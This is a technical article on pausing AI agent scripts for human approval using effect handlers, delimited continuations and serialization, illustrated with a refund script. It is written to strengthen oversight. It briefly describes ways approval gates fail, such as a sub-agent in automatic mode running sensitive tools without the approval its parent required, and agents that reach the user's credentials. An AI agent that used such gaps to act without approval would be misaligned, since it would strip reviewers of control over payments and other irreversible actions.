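# Pausing AI agent programs for human approval with captured continuations

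## Operations, handlers and continuations

Human approval is a safeguard for AI agents, systems in which a language model acts on the world through software. The agent's program stops before a sensitive step, a person accepts or refuses the step, and the program continues or ends. The person may take a minute or a weekend to answer, and until then the system has to keep the program's unfinished state, including the facts it has looked up and the steps it has yet to run. Programming-language research studied this problem for reasons unrelated to AI, and its vocabulary fits closely. The program requests an *operation*, a *handler* receives the request, and the *continuation* is the rest of the program, treated as a value that other code can hold and run later.

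### Agents, tool calls and scripts

Here, an agent is a language model with tools. A tool is a function that the model can request but cannot run. The software around the model runs it and returns the result. Each request is known as a tool call. Many agents make one call at a time. The model writes an object in JSON, a text format for data, with the tool's name and arguments, then reads the result before writing the next call. Other agents write a script that uses the tools as ordinary functions, and the surrounding software runs the script.

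Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) write in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* that single calls are still the dominant form in deployed systems, but they name only one such system in support. They also compared single calls with scripts on 309 benchmark tasks with 14 models, and scripts did as well or better for 11 of the models. The other three, all from OpenAI, scored between 19.7 and 26.9 percentage points lower with scripts because they wrote a literal backslash and "n" where the script needed a line break, and the script failed to run. Every tool in the experiment was a stub that recorded its arguments and contacted no outside service, so the experiment tested whether models can write correct calls but not how well a script works when one of its calls has to wait.

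Scripts appeal mostly because they save work for the model. Anthropic points out that each individual tool call requires a full pass through the model, while a script can run loops and conditions without one. The saving depends on the task. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the documentation for its version of the technique, reports two internal tests. On a benchmark with 75 tools, scripts cut billed input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) by roughly 38 percent with no change in accuracy. On another, where each turn makes only one or two calls in sequence, scripts cost about 8 percent more. Several groups have still built on the idea. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) traces it from CodeAct, a research project that replaced JSON calls with executable Python, through the OpenHands agent platform to products from Anthropic and Cloudflare.

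The amount of state to save for an approval depends on whether the agent makes single calls or runs a script. An agent that makes single calls pauses between two turns of the model, so the conversation so far and the tool definitions are nearly everything the next turn needs. A script pauses partway through its execution, and the conversation does not include its variables or the line it had reached. To continue a paused script through Anthropic's interface, the developer must therefore send the identifier of the container, the isolated environment in which the script is running, along with the conversation and the tool's result. The interface rejects requests without the identifier.

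### The refund script

Suppose that an agent working through customer complaints writes the following, in a simplified Python.

```
1  with approval_gate:
2      ticket  = read_ticket("T-1042")
3      order   = look_up_order(ticket.order_id)
4      amount  = order.total                  # 480 dollars
5      receipt = refund(order.id, amount)     # needs approval
6      message = "Refunded $" + amount + ", reference " + receipt.id
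7      send_email(ticket.customer, message)
8  take_next_ticket()
```

Lines 4 and 6 only compute values. Lines 2, 3, 5 and 7 have side effects, meaning they do something beyond that. Line 2 reads from a ticket system, line 3 queries a database, line 5 moves money and line 7 sends an e-mail. Payments and e-mails are hard to take back, which is why the company wants a person to review the payment on line 5 before it takes effect.

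In the style of programming that matters here, line 5 does not itself move the money. It issues an operation, a named request for a side effect, and other code carries the request out. An operation has a type with two halves, one for what the program sends and one for what it gets back:

refund : (order id × amount) → receipt

The handler is the code that receives the operation and determines what happens and whether the program continues. On line 1, `with` installs a handler around lines 2 to 7. This handler is an approval gate, which holds an operation until a person approves or rejects it. It carries out the other three operations immediately.

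The script names its operations but does not define what they do, so a developer can change their behavior without editing the script. *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (Wang, 2025) demonstrated this in Python with scripts that call language models. The same script could run with handlers that sent its calls to a real model or, for testing, with a handler that answered them from a recorded trace. Similarly, an engineer can run the refund script with a handler that returns a made-up receipt and check the e-mail without touching a bank account. The engineer can also add the approval gate without changing how the model writes scripts. This helps somewhat with safety, since the gate does not depend on the model to request approval.

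### What an effect handler adds to an exception handler

Most programmers already know one kind of handler, the exception handler. When a program hits an error, it can *raise* an exception. The language runtime then finds the nearest enclosing exception handler and runs its code. The handler receives information about the error, but the runtime discards the unfinished work between the handler and the point where the exception was raised.

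*Effect handlers for user-defined effects*, a textbook chapter on OCaml, compares exception handlers and effect handlers using a function that adds up a list of numbers written as text. Some entries, such as "xxx", are not numbers. With an exception handler, the program prints a warning, drops the sum and returns a default value. In the second version, an effect handler receives the faulty entry and the continuation `k`. The handler prints a warning and resumes `k` with the number 0, so the failed conversion appears to return 0 and the addition moves to the next entry. For the list "1", "xxx", "2", "yyy", this version prints two warnings and returns 3.

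Had the refund script used an exception, line 5 would raise something like `ApprovalNeeded`. The exception handler could notify a manager, and that is about all it could do. By the time the manager agrees, `ticket`, `order` and `amount` have vanished along with the script's position, and the only way forward is to start again at line 2. (Some systems do start again on purpose, and feed the script stored results so that it does not repeat its earlier side effects.)

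An effect handler allows the more direct route. Yu (2025), in *Evaluate the Stack Management in Effect Handlers using the libseff C Library*, describes what happens in four steps, which on line 5 run as follows:

1. The script stops at `refund`.
2. Control passes to the approval gate.
3. The gate receives the order number, the amount of $480 and the continuation.
4. The gate does something with the continuation, for instance resumes it at once or puts it away.

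The fourth step offers many options because the continuation is an ordinary value that code can pass to a function or store in a data structure.

The construct goes back to *Handlers of Algebraic Effects* (Plotkin and Pretnar, 2009), which gave exception handlers an algebraic treatment and extended it to other effects, including input and output, state and nondeterminism. "Algebraic" means that a set of operations, with equations between them, describes the effect. In the longer journal version, *Handling Algebraic Effects* (Plotkin and Pretnar, 2013), exceptions are a limiting case. The operation `raise` has the type exception → 0, where 0 is a type with no values, so the handler has no value to resume with.

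The type of `refund` ends in a receipt instead. Whoever can produce a receipt can restart the script.

### What the continuation of the refund call contains

At line 5 the script is waiting for one missing value, the receipt. Everything that it will do once it has that value, as far as the end of the `with` block, is the continuation of the call. Written out as a function, with a customer's address filled in for illustration, it would look like this:

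```
def k(receipt):
    message = "Refunded $" + 480 + ", reference " + receipt.id
    send_email("dana@example.com", message)
```

So the continuation holds code (the assignment to `receipt` and lines 6 and 7) and data (the local values that code still uses). The table covers the script item by item.

| Item | In the continuation of line 5? |
|---|---|
| `receipt` | No. It is the gap that the resumption fills |
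| `amount` | Yes, line 6 prints it |
| `ticket` | Yes, line 7 needs the customer's address |
| `order` | Not needed, since no later line uses it |
| Lines 2 to 4 | No, they have already run |
| Lines 6 and 7 | Yes |
| Line 8 | No, it lies outside the handler |

The entry for `order` describes the minimum a continuation must keep, but real systems often keep more. In OCaml, according to the same textbook chapter, the handled block runs on its own call stack (the memory in which a running program keeps its local values and its place in each function), and the continuation is that stack. Capturing it requires no copying, but it also keeps whatever else is on the stack, which here could include the full order record. That hardly matters for a pause of a few milliseconds. If the continuation is stored over a weekend, somebody should know that it may contain a customer's purchase details as well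 as the two values it needs.

The continuation `k` contains the ticket as line 2 read it and the total as line 4 found it, but it does not capture the outside world. If the customer withdraws the complaint on Saturday, `k` still contains the ticket and total from Friday.

### Why the continuation stops at the handler

Line 8 does belong to the continuation in the oldest sense of the word. *Continuations and control operators* (Leroy, 2024) defines the continuation of a point in a program as all the computations that remain until the whole program finishes. At line 5, that includes the e-mail, the next ticket, the rest of the day's queue, and whatever the server does when it shuts down. Saving all of this for one refund would mean saving the entire process. Resuming it would be worse, because when the manager approved the refund on Monday, the server would drop the Monday tickets it was handling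 and go back to Friday's queue.

A *delimited* continuation runs from the operation to the enclosing handler and no further. *Continuing WebAssembly with Effect Handlers* (Phipps-Costin, Rossberg and colleagues, 2023), a proposal to add effect handlers to a widely used low-level code format, says that a continuation corresponds to the current stack and a delimited one to a segment of it. Because it ends at the handler, a delimited continuation is smaller than one that covers the whole stack, and it behaves like a function. It takes a receipt, does its work, and returns to the code that called it, which can then mark the approval as completed.

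The boundary also lets the agent keep working during the wait. If the gate stores `k` and returns without resuming it, the `with` block is over for the moment and line 8 runs, so the agent takes the next ticket while the refund for this one is pending. The OCaml chapter builds cooperative threads in much the same way. When a thread gives up its turn, its handler queues the continuation and starts another thread. An approval gate differs mainly in that a person decides when the continuation leaves the queue.

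The programmer therefore has to decide where to put the handler. A gate around lines 2 to 7 captures one ticket's work, but a gate around the agent's whole loop would again capture the queue and lose most of the advantage.

### Waiting in memory and waiting as data

A pause doesn't strictly require any of this. The shortest approval gate sends the manager a message and then blocks the thread running the script (one strand of execution inside a process) until an answer arrives. Wang's Python handlers would have to work this way, since each is a function that receives the operation's arguments but no continuation, and resumes the script by returning. While the thread is blocked, the rest of the program exists as the live stack beneath the waiting call, but no code can move it elsewhere.

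A blocked thread is adequate when the approver answers within seconds. But its stack is held in the memory of one process, which can crash or be restarted when the machine reboots or an engineer deploys a new version. The thread is then lost, along with the value of `ticket` and the record that it had stopped at line 5, so no program is waiting for the answer when the manager clicks "approve".

A time limit can end the wait for approval even if nothing crashes. In Anthropic's system, a script pauses at each tool call and continues when the result arrives, but a pending call times out after about four minutes and raises an error inside the script. The model then typically retries the call. A manager who answers after the timeout would find the original request expired and perhaps a second one in its place. Anthropic saves idle containers after about five minutes and can restore them for 30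 days, so the script's environment outlasts the pending call. The documentation lists tools that need immediate user feedback between calls as a weak fit.

Capturing the continuation frees the thread, but the continuation does not by itself survive a restart. In *Continuations*, Kaufmann and Popa (2024) describe Congame, their platform for economics experiments. Congame shows a participant a web page and suspends the study, without keeping a thread waiting, until the participant clicks. The server stores the continuation in a table under the web address behind the button. When the participant clicks, the server looks up the continuation, resumes it and deletes it from the table, so that nobody can go back and repeat a step. The table is in memory, so redeploying the server empties it. Congame therefore also saves each participant's position in the study outside the running program, as a list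 of identifiers, and uses it to return them to the step they had reached.

A survey needs to save only its position, because a participant who sees the same page again loses very little. The refund script has to resume at line 5 with `ticket` and `amount` unchanged, and without issuing the refund twice. Its continuation therefore has to be data that one process can write to a disk or a database, and that another can read and run after the first has ended.

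Building such a gate involves three tasks. The handler must intercept the refund before any money moves. The system must then save the rest of the script in storage that outlives the process. After the manager answers, some process must resume the script from line 5 with a receipt or a refusal, possibly days later and on a machine that never ran lines 2 to 4.

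## Writing the approval handler

When the refund script reaches line 5, the approval gate receives the refund's arguments and the continuation `k`. The gate takes fewer than twenty lines of code, and most of the difficulty is in handling answers other than a plain yes.

### The rule for a handled operation

Bauer and Pretnar (2012), in *Programming with Algebraic Effects and Handlers*, describe the rule in words, and Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, the definition of a programming language for agent systems, give it in symbols. In slightly simplified notation:

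```
handle E[op(v)] with h   →   body, with v for x and K for k

    where  h contains the clause   op(x), k ⇒ body
    and    K = λz. handle E[z] with h
```

`E` is a context, meaning a program with a hole at the point that runs next, and `E[op(v)]` is that program with the request `op(v)` in the hole. The arrow stands for one step of execution. On its left, a program inside a handled block requests the operation `op` with arguments `v`. On its right the block has gone, and the handler's clause for `op` runs in its place. The clause gets `v`, and it gets `K`, a function that takes a value `z`, puts it in the hole and carries on from there under the same handler. (If `E` contains a nearer handler for `op`, the request goes to that one instead.)

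At line 5, `op` is `refund`, `v` is the order number and 480, and `E` is `receipt = [ ]` followed by lines 6 and 7. The right-hand side issues the refund only if the clause contains code to do so.

The continuation `K` contains the handler `h`, which makes `h` a *deep* handler. A *shallow* handler does not wrap the continuation. *On the Expressive Power of User-Defined Effects* (2016) explains that putting the handler back around the continuation makes it treat later operations in the same way. This affects the safety of an approval gate. If the script issued a second refund after line 5, a deep gate would hold it like the first. With a shallow gate, if the programmer forgot to reinstall the handler, approving the first refund would let the second through. The OCaml manual, in *Chapter 12 Language extensions*, recommends deep handlers wherever they fit.

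### The gate, line by line

Python's `with` blocks do not give a handler its continuation, so the listing below extends the `with` notation. Each clause names the operation, its arguments and the continuation `k`. The function `raise_at(k, error)` resumes `k` by raising `error` at the point where the script stopped.

```
10  handler approval_gate:
11      on refund(order_id, amount), k:
12          id = new_id()
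13          pending[id] = (order_id, amount, k)
14          notify_reviewer(id, order_id, amount)
15          return "pending"
16      on any other operation op(v), k:
17          return k(execute(op, v))
18
19  def decide(id, answer):
20      order_id, amount, k = pending.pop(id)
21      match answer:
22          case Approve():         k(pay(order_id, amount))
23          case ApproveWith(new):  k(pay(order_id, new))
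24          case Refuse(reason):    k(Refused(reason))
25          case Cancel(reason):    raise_at(k, RefundCancelled(reason))
26          case Expired():         raise_at(k, ApprovalExpired())
```

On Friday and Monday the following happens.

1. Line 2 issues `read_ticket`. The clause on line 16 catches it, and line 17 reads the ticket and resumes the script at once. The same happens with the order on line 3. Line 4 issues no operation, so the gate plays no part.
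2. Line 5 issues `refund` with $480, and the clause on line 11 runs.
3. Line 13 puts `k` away and line 14 writes to the manager. The clause then returns "pending", which becomes the result of the whole `with` block, and the agent goes on to line 8.
4. On Monday the manager clicks "approve", and the server calls `decide`. Line 20 takes the entry out of the table.
5. Line 22 pays the customer, obtains a receipt and calls `k` with it. Line 6 builds the message. Line 7 issues `send_email`, and since the gate is part of `k`, line 16 catches this operation too and the e-mail goes out.

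The table `pending` still lives in the memory of one process here.

### What each answer lets the agent do

| Answer | What line 5 receives | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | A receipt for $480 | Finish the script |
| Approve a different amount | A receipt for that amount | Finish, if the script reads the amount from the receipt |
| Refuse with a value | A refusal and its reason | Take another branch, such as offering a replacement |
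| Refuse with an error | An error raised at the call | Run clean-up code, then stop or write a new script |
| Expire | An error of a different type | Ask again, or ask someone else |

Approving a refund with a changed amount breaks the refund script. Suppose the manager lowers the refund to $400 because the customer kept one item. Line 23 pays $400, but `k` captured `amount` on Friday, so line 6 still writes "Refunded $480" in the e-mail to the customer. To avoid this, the model has to write the script to print `receipt.amount` from the start. If it can't be relied on to do so, the gate should refuse the request and suggest $400 in the reason, so that the model writes a new script with the right figure.

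When a reviewer edits an action, the system also needs to record what changed. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing hashes, or short fingerprints, of the original, the edit and the result. The component that performs the action then accepts only data that matches the hash of the result. For the refund, this would stop anyone from paying $480 on an approval for $400, but it would not correct the e-mail.

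Refusing with a value requires a change to the operation's type. Line 5 expects a receipt, and a refusal isn't one, so the type has to become

refund : (order id × amount) → receipt + refusal

where "+" means "one or the other". The script then has to test which of the two it got. As written, line 6 asks a refusal for its `id` and crashes, which is lucky. Had the message left out the reference number, the script would have told the customer about a refund that nobody made. In return for the extra test, the agent gets the most room: it still has the ticket and the order, it knows the reason, and it can act on both.

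An error suits scripts that were not written to handle a refusal. Sivaramakrishnan, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrofitting Effect Handlers onto OCaml*, added a primitive named `discontinue` for this purpose, and line 25 imitates it. Their example is an ordinary function that copies one file to another and closes both if anything goes wrong. When its handler discontinues the continuation, the read call raises an error as if the read had failed, and the existing code closes the files. However, scripts often catch errors in order to retry. A script that retries after any error would resend the manager the request she has just turned down, so the gate should use a distinct error type that the surrounding software does not retry.

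Expiry needs a separate answer from refusal because no person has judged the refund. The agent may be right to repeat an expired request or try a different approver, whereas repeating a refused request would pester the person who refused it. When the deadline passes, a timer calls `decide` with `Expired()`, and that timer must survive a restart.

### Why the gate must not drop the continuation

A simpler way to refuse is to delete the entry and never call `k`. The rule permits this, and in ETAS a clause can end with `finish`, which returns a result for the whole block and discards the continuation. Refusing this way would be harmless for the script as printed.

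Suppose, though, that line 3 also locks the order so nobody else can change it, and that the lock is released in a `finally` block, which runs however the script exits the `try` block. The `finally` block is part of the continuation `k`. If the gate drops `k`, the block never runs and the order stays locked, even though no program is working on it.

Automatic memory management doesn't solve this. According to the notes to OCaml's *package multicont*, a library for copying continuations, dropping a continuation frees its memory but doesn't clean up the resources it acquired, and programmers should use `discontinue` instead. OCaml's own implementation can leak the memory too. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues allocate each handled block's stack outside the garbage-collected heap and free it when the block returns or fails, but an abandoned block does neither. A user reported this leak in the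 OCaml forum thread *Memory leak when converting coroutine (with effects) to sequence*. The documented remedy is to attach a finalizer that discontinues the continuation when the garbage collector finds it unreachable. One participant in the thread presumed that OCaml doesn't do this by default because of the overhead. Phipps-Costin and colleagues state that correct code for their WebAssembly extension either resumes each continuation or aborts it by injecting an error.

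For a gate, that means every entry in `pending` must leave the table through `decide`. The lock causes a second problem that no answer can fix, because the script holds it until the manager decides. A script should release locks and similar resources before it issues an operation that may wait for a person.

### Resuming once and resuming twice

OCaml's continuations are one-shot. A second attempt to continue or discontinue the same continuation raises the error `Continuation_already_resumed`, according to Arch Linux's copy of the OCaml library reference, *Effect.Deep(3)*. In the WebAssembly extension, the second attempt stops the program. For OCaml, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues expected programs to resume each continuation at most once and saw no reason to add the overhead of copying stacks. For WebAssembly, Phipps-Costin and colleagues judged repeated resumption hard to support efficiently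 or robustly in existing engines.

It is tempting to think that one-shot continuations also prevent a double refund. They don't. Suppose `decide` looked up the entry on line 20 without removing it, and the manager clicked "approve" twice. On the second click, line 22 would first evaluate `pay(order_id, amount)`, sending the customer another $480, and only then call `k` and trigger the error. The one-shot rule would prevent the second e-mail and nothing else. In the listing, `pop` prevents the second payment by removing the entry before any money moves. (Duplicate decisions that arrive at two servers need more than this.)

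A compiler can catch some of these mistakes earlier. *Capture Now, Consume Later* (2025) defines a wrapper, `resumeOnce`, that turns a reusable continuation into one that the first call uses up, so a second call in the code is a compile-time type error. The check applies only to calls in the program's text, so it doesn't cover two copies of a continuation saved to disk.

A handler can resume a *multi-shot* continuation any number of times. In an appendix, Wang gives the standard use, backtracking search, in which the handler resumes the program with "true" and, if that fails, resumes the same continuation with "false". An agent could use this before it does anything irreversible. Suppose the script must choose between offering a refund and a replacement, and issues an operation `choose("refund", "replacement")` just after line 3. The handler resumes with each option in turn, collects the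 resulting plans, and shows the manager both. If the code in each branch only reads and computes, the worst outcome is a repeated database query.

Resuming a continuation more than once causes problems when the branches share something that only one of them should use. *Soundly Handling Linearity* (2023) shows this with a bug in Links, a research language that combined multi-shot handlers with communication channels that its types treat as use-once. Resuming twice used a channel twice, and the type checker did not report an error. The paper fixes this by having the types track how many times each continuation may run. A payment is also a use-once resource, so it is reasonable to use multi-shot continuations for planning and a one-shot continuation from the first operation with a lasting effect.

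### Separating policy from execution

The gate above requests approval from a person for every refund and also carries out the payment. A company will want to change these two jobs separately. Nested handlers make this possible because an operation that a handler doesn't list passes to the next enclosing handler.

```
30  with payments:              # carries operations out
31      with approval_gate:     # holds "ask", passes on the rest
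32          with policy:        # allows, refuses or asks
33              (lines 2 to 7 of the script)
34
35  handler policy:
36      on refund(order_id, amount), k:
37          if amount <= 50:   return k(pay(order_id, amount))
38          if amount > 1000:  return k(Refused("over the agent limit"))
39          return k(ask(order_id, amount))
```

The limits in this example are invented. A $30 refund becomes the operation `pay`, which the gate does not list, so it reaches `payments` without anyone's approval. `policy` handles a $2,000 refund itself. The $480 refund becomes `ask`. The gate's clause on line 11 now handles `ask` instead of `refund`, so the gate stores the continuation and notifies the manager. To change the limits, a developer edits only `policy`.

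A handler's position relative to the gate also determines which version of it runs after the pause. `policy` is inside the gate, so it is stored with the continuation and still applies Friday's limits on Monday. `payments` is outside the gate and isn't stored, so the server has to install it again around `decide`, and gets Monday's version. If the company lowers its limit on Sunday after a fraud, only a check in `payments` will use the new limit. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system instead fixes the policy version when a transaction begins and checks the approval against that version. This keeps the audit record clean, but the system may enforce a rule that is no longer in force.

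Wang's Python handlers are the closest published example of this layering. `with` blocks build a stack of handlers. Each operation goes to the topmost handler that lists it, and any operation that handler issues goes to the handlers below it. Wang measured the approach on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers into an expression worth 24. The script explored a tree of partial solutions, and swapping one handler made its model calls run in parallel instead of one after another. On three inputs, the sequential version took between 413 and 465 seconds and the parallel version between 34 and 37. The speedups of 11.17, 13.41 and 13.27 average about 12.6, although the paper's text gives the average as 10.88. Three puzzles on one laptop-class machine with one model are weak evidence for a specific speedup, and the gain comes from parallel calls, with no human involved.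 The experiment does support the claim about modularity, since the script stayed the same.

Wang's handlers never receive `k`, but they can still produce every result in the table. They can return a receipt, return a refusal, or raise an error, which appears at the call. A team that can tolerate a blocked thread can therefore write the whole approval gate this way.

Layering protects the refund only if the script can't reach the payment service by another route. Bindschaedler and colleagues call the necessary condition *credential confinement*, meaning that the component that performs the action holds the credential for it and the agent's process does not. They note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with the user's own credentials within reach. In the refund system, the process that runs `payments` should hold the payment key, and the model's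 script should run in a separate process. Delegation can also bypass approval. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report about the agent Goose, in which a parent session required approval for sensitive tools but started a sub-agent in automatic mode, and the sub-agent ran those tools without asking.

ETAS checks for such gaps before the program runs. Its compiler works out the order in which a program may issue operations, including those that a handler intercepts, and compares it with a declared rule such as "an approval request comes before any write". In a test of six small programs, it accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four faulty ones. The rule doesn't cover the answers to requests, so a program still satisfies it if it writes after approval is refused, or writes five times after a single request. The language leaves both cases to an `if` in the program and to a separate check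 by the host, the software that performs the write. The host checks the actual arguments and the consent given for them.

### What the reviewer must see

Line 14 sends the manager an order number and an amount. That isn't enough to judge a refund. She needs to know which operation is waiting, with what arguments, why the agent wants it, and what the script will do once it has the receipt. For the $480 refund the request might look like this:

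| Field | Content | Where the gate finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Refund to the customer's card | The name of the operation |
| Arguments | This order, $480, the full order total | `v` |
| Reason | "Item arrived broken", with the ticket attached | Neither `v` nor `k` in usable form |
| What follows | An e-mail to the customer confirming $480 | `k`, with some work |

The reason is missing because `refund` has no parameter for it, and the simplest repair is to add one. But the model writes that text, and the manager is there to check the model's judgment, so the gate should show the ticket and the order record beside it. Bindschaedler and colleagues require the system to assemble this evidence by fixed rules and to store exactly what the reviewer saw, along with the reviewer's identity, the policy version and the display software version. They point out that a log entry reading "Alice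 approved" does not identify what the approval covered. Anything the reviewer learned outside the stored evidence, such as from a phone call to the customer, cannot be recovered. They tested the design by reconstructing records from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance, which shows that such records are feasible to build, but they did not compare the design with an approval system in use.

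The steps after the refund are harder to show because `k` is a function, which code can call but in most languages can't inspect. One option is to print the rest of the script with the known values filled in, which works well for two lines but not for two hundred. Another is to use the nested handlers. The gate copies `k` and resumes the copy with an invented receipt, inside a handler that records each operation instead of performing it. The manager can then read the full e-mail before she decides. This requires a multi-shot continuation, or a library that copies one-shot ones. It also requires the arrangement in lines 30 to 33, because the single gate in lines 10 to 17 would actually send the e-mail. The preview must also stop if the script issues another refund. Otherwise that refund would reach the gate inside `k`, and the manager would receive a second request for a refund that the script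 hasn't actually requested yet.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

In *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, McCann (2026) uses a mathematical proof to examine whether a layer of checks around an agent's operations can be trusted to stop what it should and leave the rest alone. The proof is written in Rocq, a program that verifies each step, and has 36 modules, about 12,000 lines and 454 theorems, with no step left unproved.

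The model represents a program as a tree with three kinds of node. `Ret(v)` is a finished program with result `v`, `Tau(t)` is a silent step followed by `t`, and `Vis(e, k)` is a program that has issued the request `e` and continues as `k` once it has an answer. At line 5 the refund script is `Vis(refund(order, 480), k)`, so the model fits the approval gate closely. A wrapper G takes any handler `h` and adds checks:

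```
G(h)(d) = run the checks on d
          if they pass:  perform h(d), record it, return its result
          otherwise:     spin
```

where `spin` is a program that takes silent steps for ever. McCann proves two main theorems about it. *Safety* covers every program and every handler: under G, no outside effect occurs without a passed check. *Transparency* covers runs in which all the checks pass: the program then has the same outside effects in the same order, and the same result, as it would have had without G, once one disregards the records that the checks themselves leave.

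Much of this still applies if the manager's approval replaces one of the checks. The safety theorem holds for any script, including code written by a confused or manipulated model. It also holds however poor the check is, even if the manager approves everything without reading it.

Refusal fits McCann's model less well, because a refused program loops forever. McCann says explicitly that this gives up termination in exchange for safety. The program never receives a refusal value, so it can't run clean-up code or release the lock on the order, and the agent can't offer a replacement. From outside, a refused script looks the same as one whose manager hasn't answered. Looping is technically convenient because an endless program fits any result type, whereas returning a refusal means adding refusals to the type of every operation, as with `refund` above. A wrapper that resumed the program with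 a refusal would also perform no outside effect at that point, so it would probably remain safe, but McCann's proof covers only the version that loops. The model has no equivalent of approval with a different amount, because each check returns only true or false.

The model also leaves out real time, which is the larger omission for human approval. The transparency theorem represents the outside world as a fixed function from requests to answers, so a request gets the same answer whenever the program makes it. The theorem also leaves out silent steps, so a pause of any finite length does not affect the result. These simplifications are fair for a check that takes a millisecond. But if approval takes a weekend, a colleague may refund the order by hand in the meantime, and under the theorem, a $480 payment on Monday would still count as a faithful execution of Friday's script.

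McCann's theorems are about the model, so they apply to a deployed system only if it implements G correctly. He tested an interpreter based on the model against more than 70,000 randomly generated request sequences and found no disagreements, which is decent evidence that the wrapper in his own runtime is correct. The approval gate in lines 10 to 26 would need its own tests, especially of line 20 and of the answers that McCann's checks cannot return.

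## Saving the suspended program as data

The continuation `k` is held in the in-memory table `pending`, so a restart between Friday and Monday would erase it. To survive, it must be *serialized*, or converted to a string of bytes that another process can load and run. Web developers needed to serialize continuations long before AI agents existed, because their programs also stop in the middle and wait for a person.

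### Web programs that waited for a form

A web server handles each request separately, so a program that asks a visitor several questions has to keep its place between pages. McCarthy (2010), in *The Two-State Solution*, gives a small example in the Racket language that asks how many numbers to add, asks for each number on its own page, and shows the sum. The programmer writes this as an ordinary loop. Whenever the program shows a form, Racket captures the continuation and links the form's button to the continuation's address. The continuation holds the numbers entered so far and the position in the loop.

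Racket's ordinary continuations can't be serialized, so a web server that uses them has to keep them in memory for every visitor who is partway through a session. The server can delete old continuations after a time limit, but McCarthy calls such limits unsound, because the visitor still has the URL and may use it at any time. Agent approvals have the same problem, since a manager may open the approval link in her inbox after the server has deleted the continuation.

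Racket therefore offers a second web language, whose continuations are plain data that a server can write to disk or give to the browser to keep. According to Racket's *Stateless Servlets*, the manual for this language, the server can restart in the middle of a long exchange and the addresses still work. The compiler achieves this by rewriting the program. It makes every continuation explicit, adds code that records each one, and replaces every function value with a data structure. The last of these steps, *defunctionalization*, would turn `k` into something like this:

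```
{ "resume_at": "line 5", "amount": 480, "customer": "dana@example.com" }
```

An ordinary function then reads the label "line 5", takes the two values from the record, and runs lines 6 and 7 with the receipt.

A developer could write the code to save that record by hand. *Reflection-based language support for the heterogeneous capture and restoration of running computations* (Milanés, Rodriguez and Ierusalimschy, 2010) shows the usual pattern, in which the program saves its data and a step number after each step, and a `switch` statement jumps to the right step on restoration. That is good enough for a company with one script and one approval. But an agent writes a new script for each ticket, and nobody adds save points to it, so the language has to save the program without relying on code in the script.

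### What the bytes must contain

Some of the state is on the call stack, in one *frame* for each function call in progress. The rest is on the heap, the memory for data that can outlive the call that created it. A complete snapshot of the refund script, stopped inside line 5, must include the following.

| Field | In the refund script | How to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Inside line 5, waiting for the result of `refund` | As a value |
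| Stack frames | One, for the `with` block; a helper function that called `refund` would add another | As values |
| Local values | `amount`, which is 480, and references to `ticket` and `order` | As values |
| Heap data | The ticket and order records | As values |
| Shared references | The customer record, if both `ticket` and `order` point to it | One copy, with two references to it |
| Code | Lines 6 and 7 | As a copy, or as a name the next process can look up |
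| Handler | The approval gate | As a name |
| Waiting operation | `refund`, the order number, 480 and the approval's identifier | As values |

A serializer can easily mishandle shared references. In the original program, `ticket` and `order` both lead to the same customer record. Suppose the script corrected the customer's address through `ticket` after the refund and then read it through `order`. It would get the corrected address. If the serializer had written two copies of the record, the script would read the old address. Milanés and colleagues criticize an earlier Lua library, Pluto, because it can't restore sharing between values that a program captures separately.

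The problem doesn't arise in a language whose data never changes, because a copy behaves exactly like the original. *Capturing and serializing continuations* demonstrates this in a small language named Valeri. Its example suspends a program halfway through adding 1 to an unknown number, converts the continuation to bytes and loads it again. Calling the loaded continuation with 2 returns 3, and calling it again with 42 returns 43. Python data can change, so a Python snapshot has to record which objects are shared.

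Deciding how far to follow references is harder. The continuation `k` includes the approval gate because the gate is a deep handler. The gate uses `pending`, which holds the continuation of every other refund awaiting approval. A serializer that followed every reference would save the company's whole queue with each refund. Loading the result would cause a worse problem, because the restored gate would have its own copy of `pending`. If the script then issued a second refund, the gate would file it in that copy, but `decide` would look in the original, so the manager's approval would have no effect.

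Kiselyov (2008), in *Persistent twice-delimited continuations and CGI programming*, ran into both problems when he added serialization to a continuation library for OCaml. His first attempts failed because the continuation referenced standard library functions, which in turn referenced an open output channel that OCaml can't serialize. Serializing everything would also have duplicated the continuation library's global state, leaving the restored continuation and the program around it with different copies. He compares this state to a system log, which a process restored from a snapshot should add to rather than replace with an old version.

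His solution is a table of functions that exist in both the old process and the new one. When the library saves a continuation, it replaces each reference to a listed function with the function's index in the table. The process that loads the continuation must run the same executable, and it replaces each index with its own copy of the function. The saved continuation extends only as far as the handler, and the library stops following references in its data when it reaches a listed function. In the refund system, references to `pending` and `notify_reviewer` need to be replaced in the same way.

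This also keeps the saved data small. An almost empty continuation took 491 bytes. The continuations of a blog application typically took about 10 kilobytes, and compression reduced them to a third of that size.

### What resists serialization

A program usually refers to an open file or network connection by a number that the operating system assigns. Milanés and colleagues point out that this number has no meaning outside the process that opened the file or connection, even on an identical machine. If line 3 left its database connection open as number 7, then on Monday number 7 could refer to a different connection or to nothing.

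Threads are difficult to save because they depend on one another. One thread may hold a lock that a second is waiting for, and a snapshot of the first doesn't include the second. Closures, which are functions together with the values they captured, are also difficult. A serializer can write the captured values, but the code is normally referenced by a memory address that is valid only for one build of the program. Kiselyov's library requires the same executable, Racket replaces the address with a label, and Unison identifies the code by a hash of its content.

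Credentials, by contrast, are too easy to serialize. An access key is a short piece of text, so if the script holds one in a variable, the snapshot contains a working key. The snapshot then stays in a database for days, where more people can probably read it than could read the process's memory. The key may also expire before the program resumes.

In all these cases except closures, the solution is to keep the resource outside the continuation, save only its name, and have the resuming process supply it again. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes this arrangement in the company's system for running model-written code. The system stores call logs and pending approvals, and the application provides the connections again when it handles an approval.

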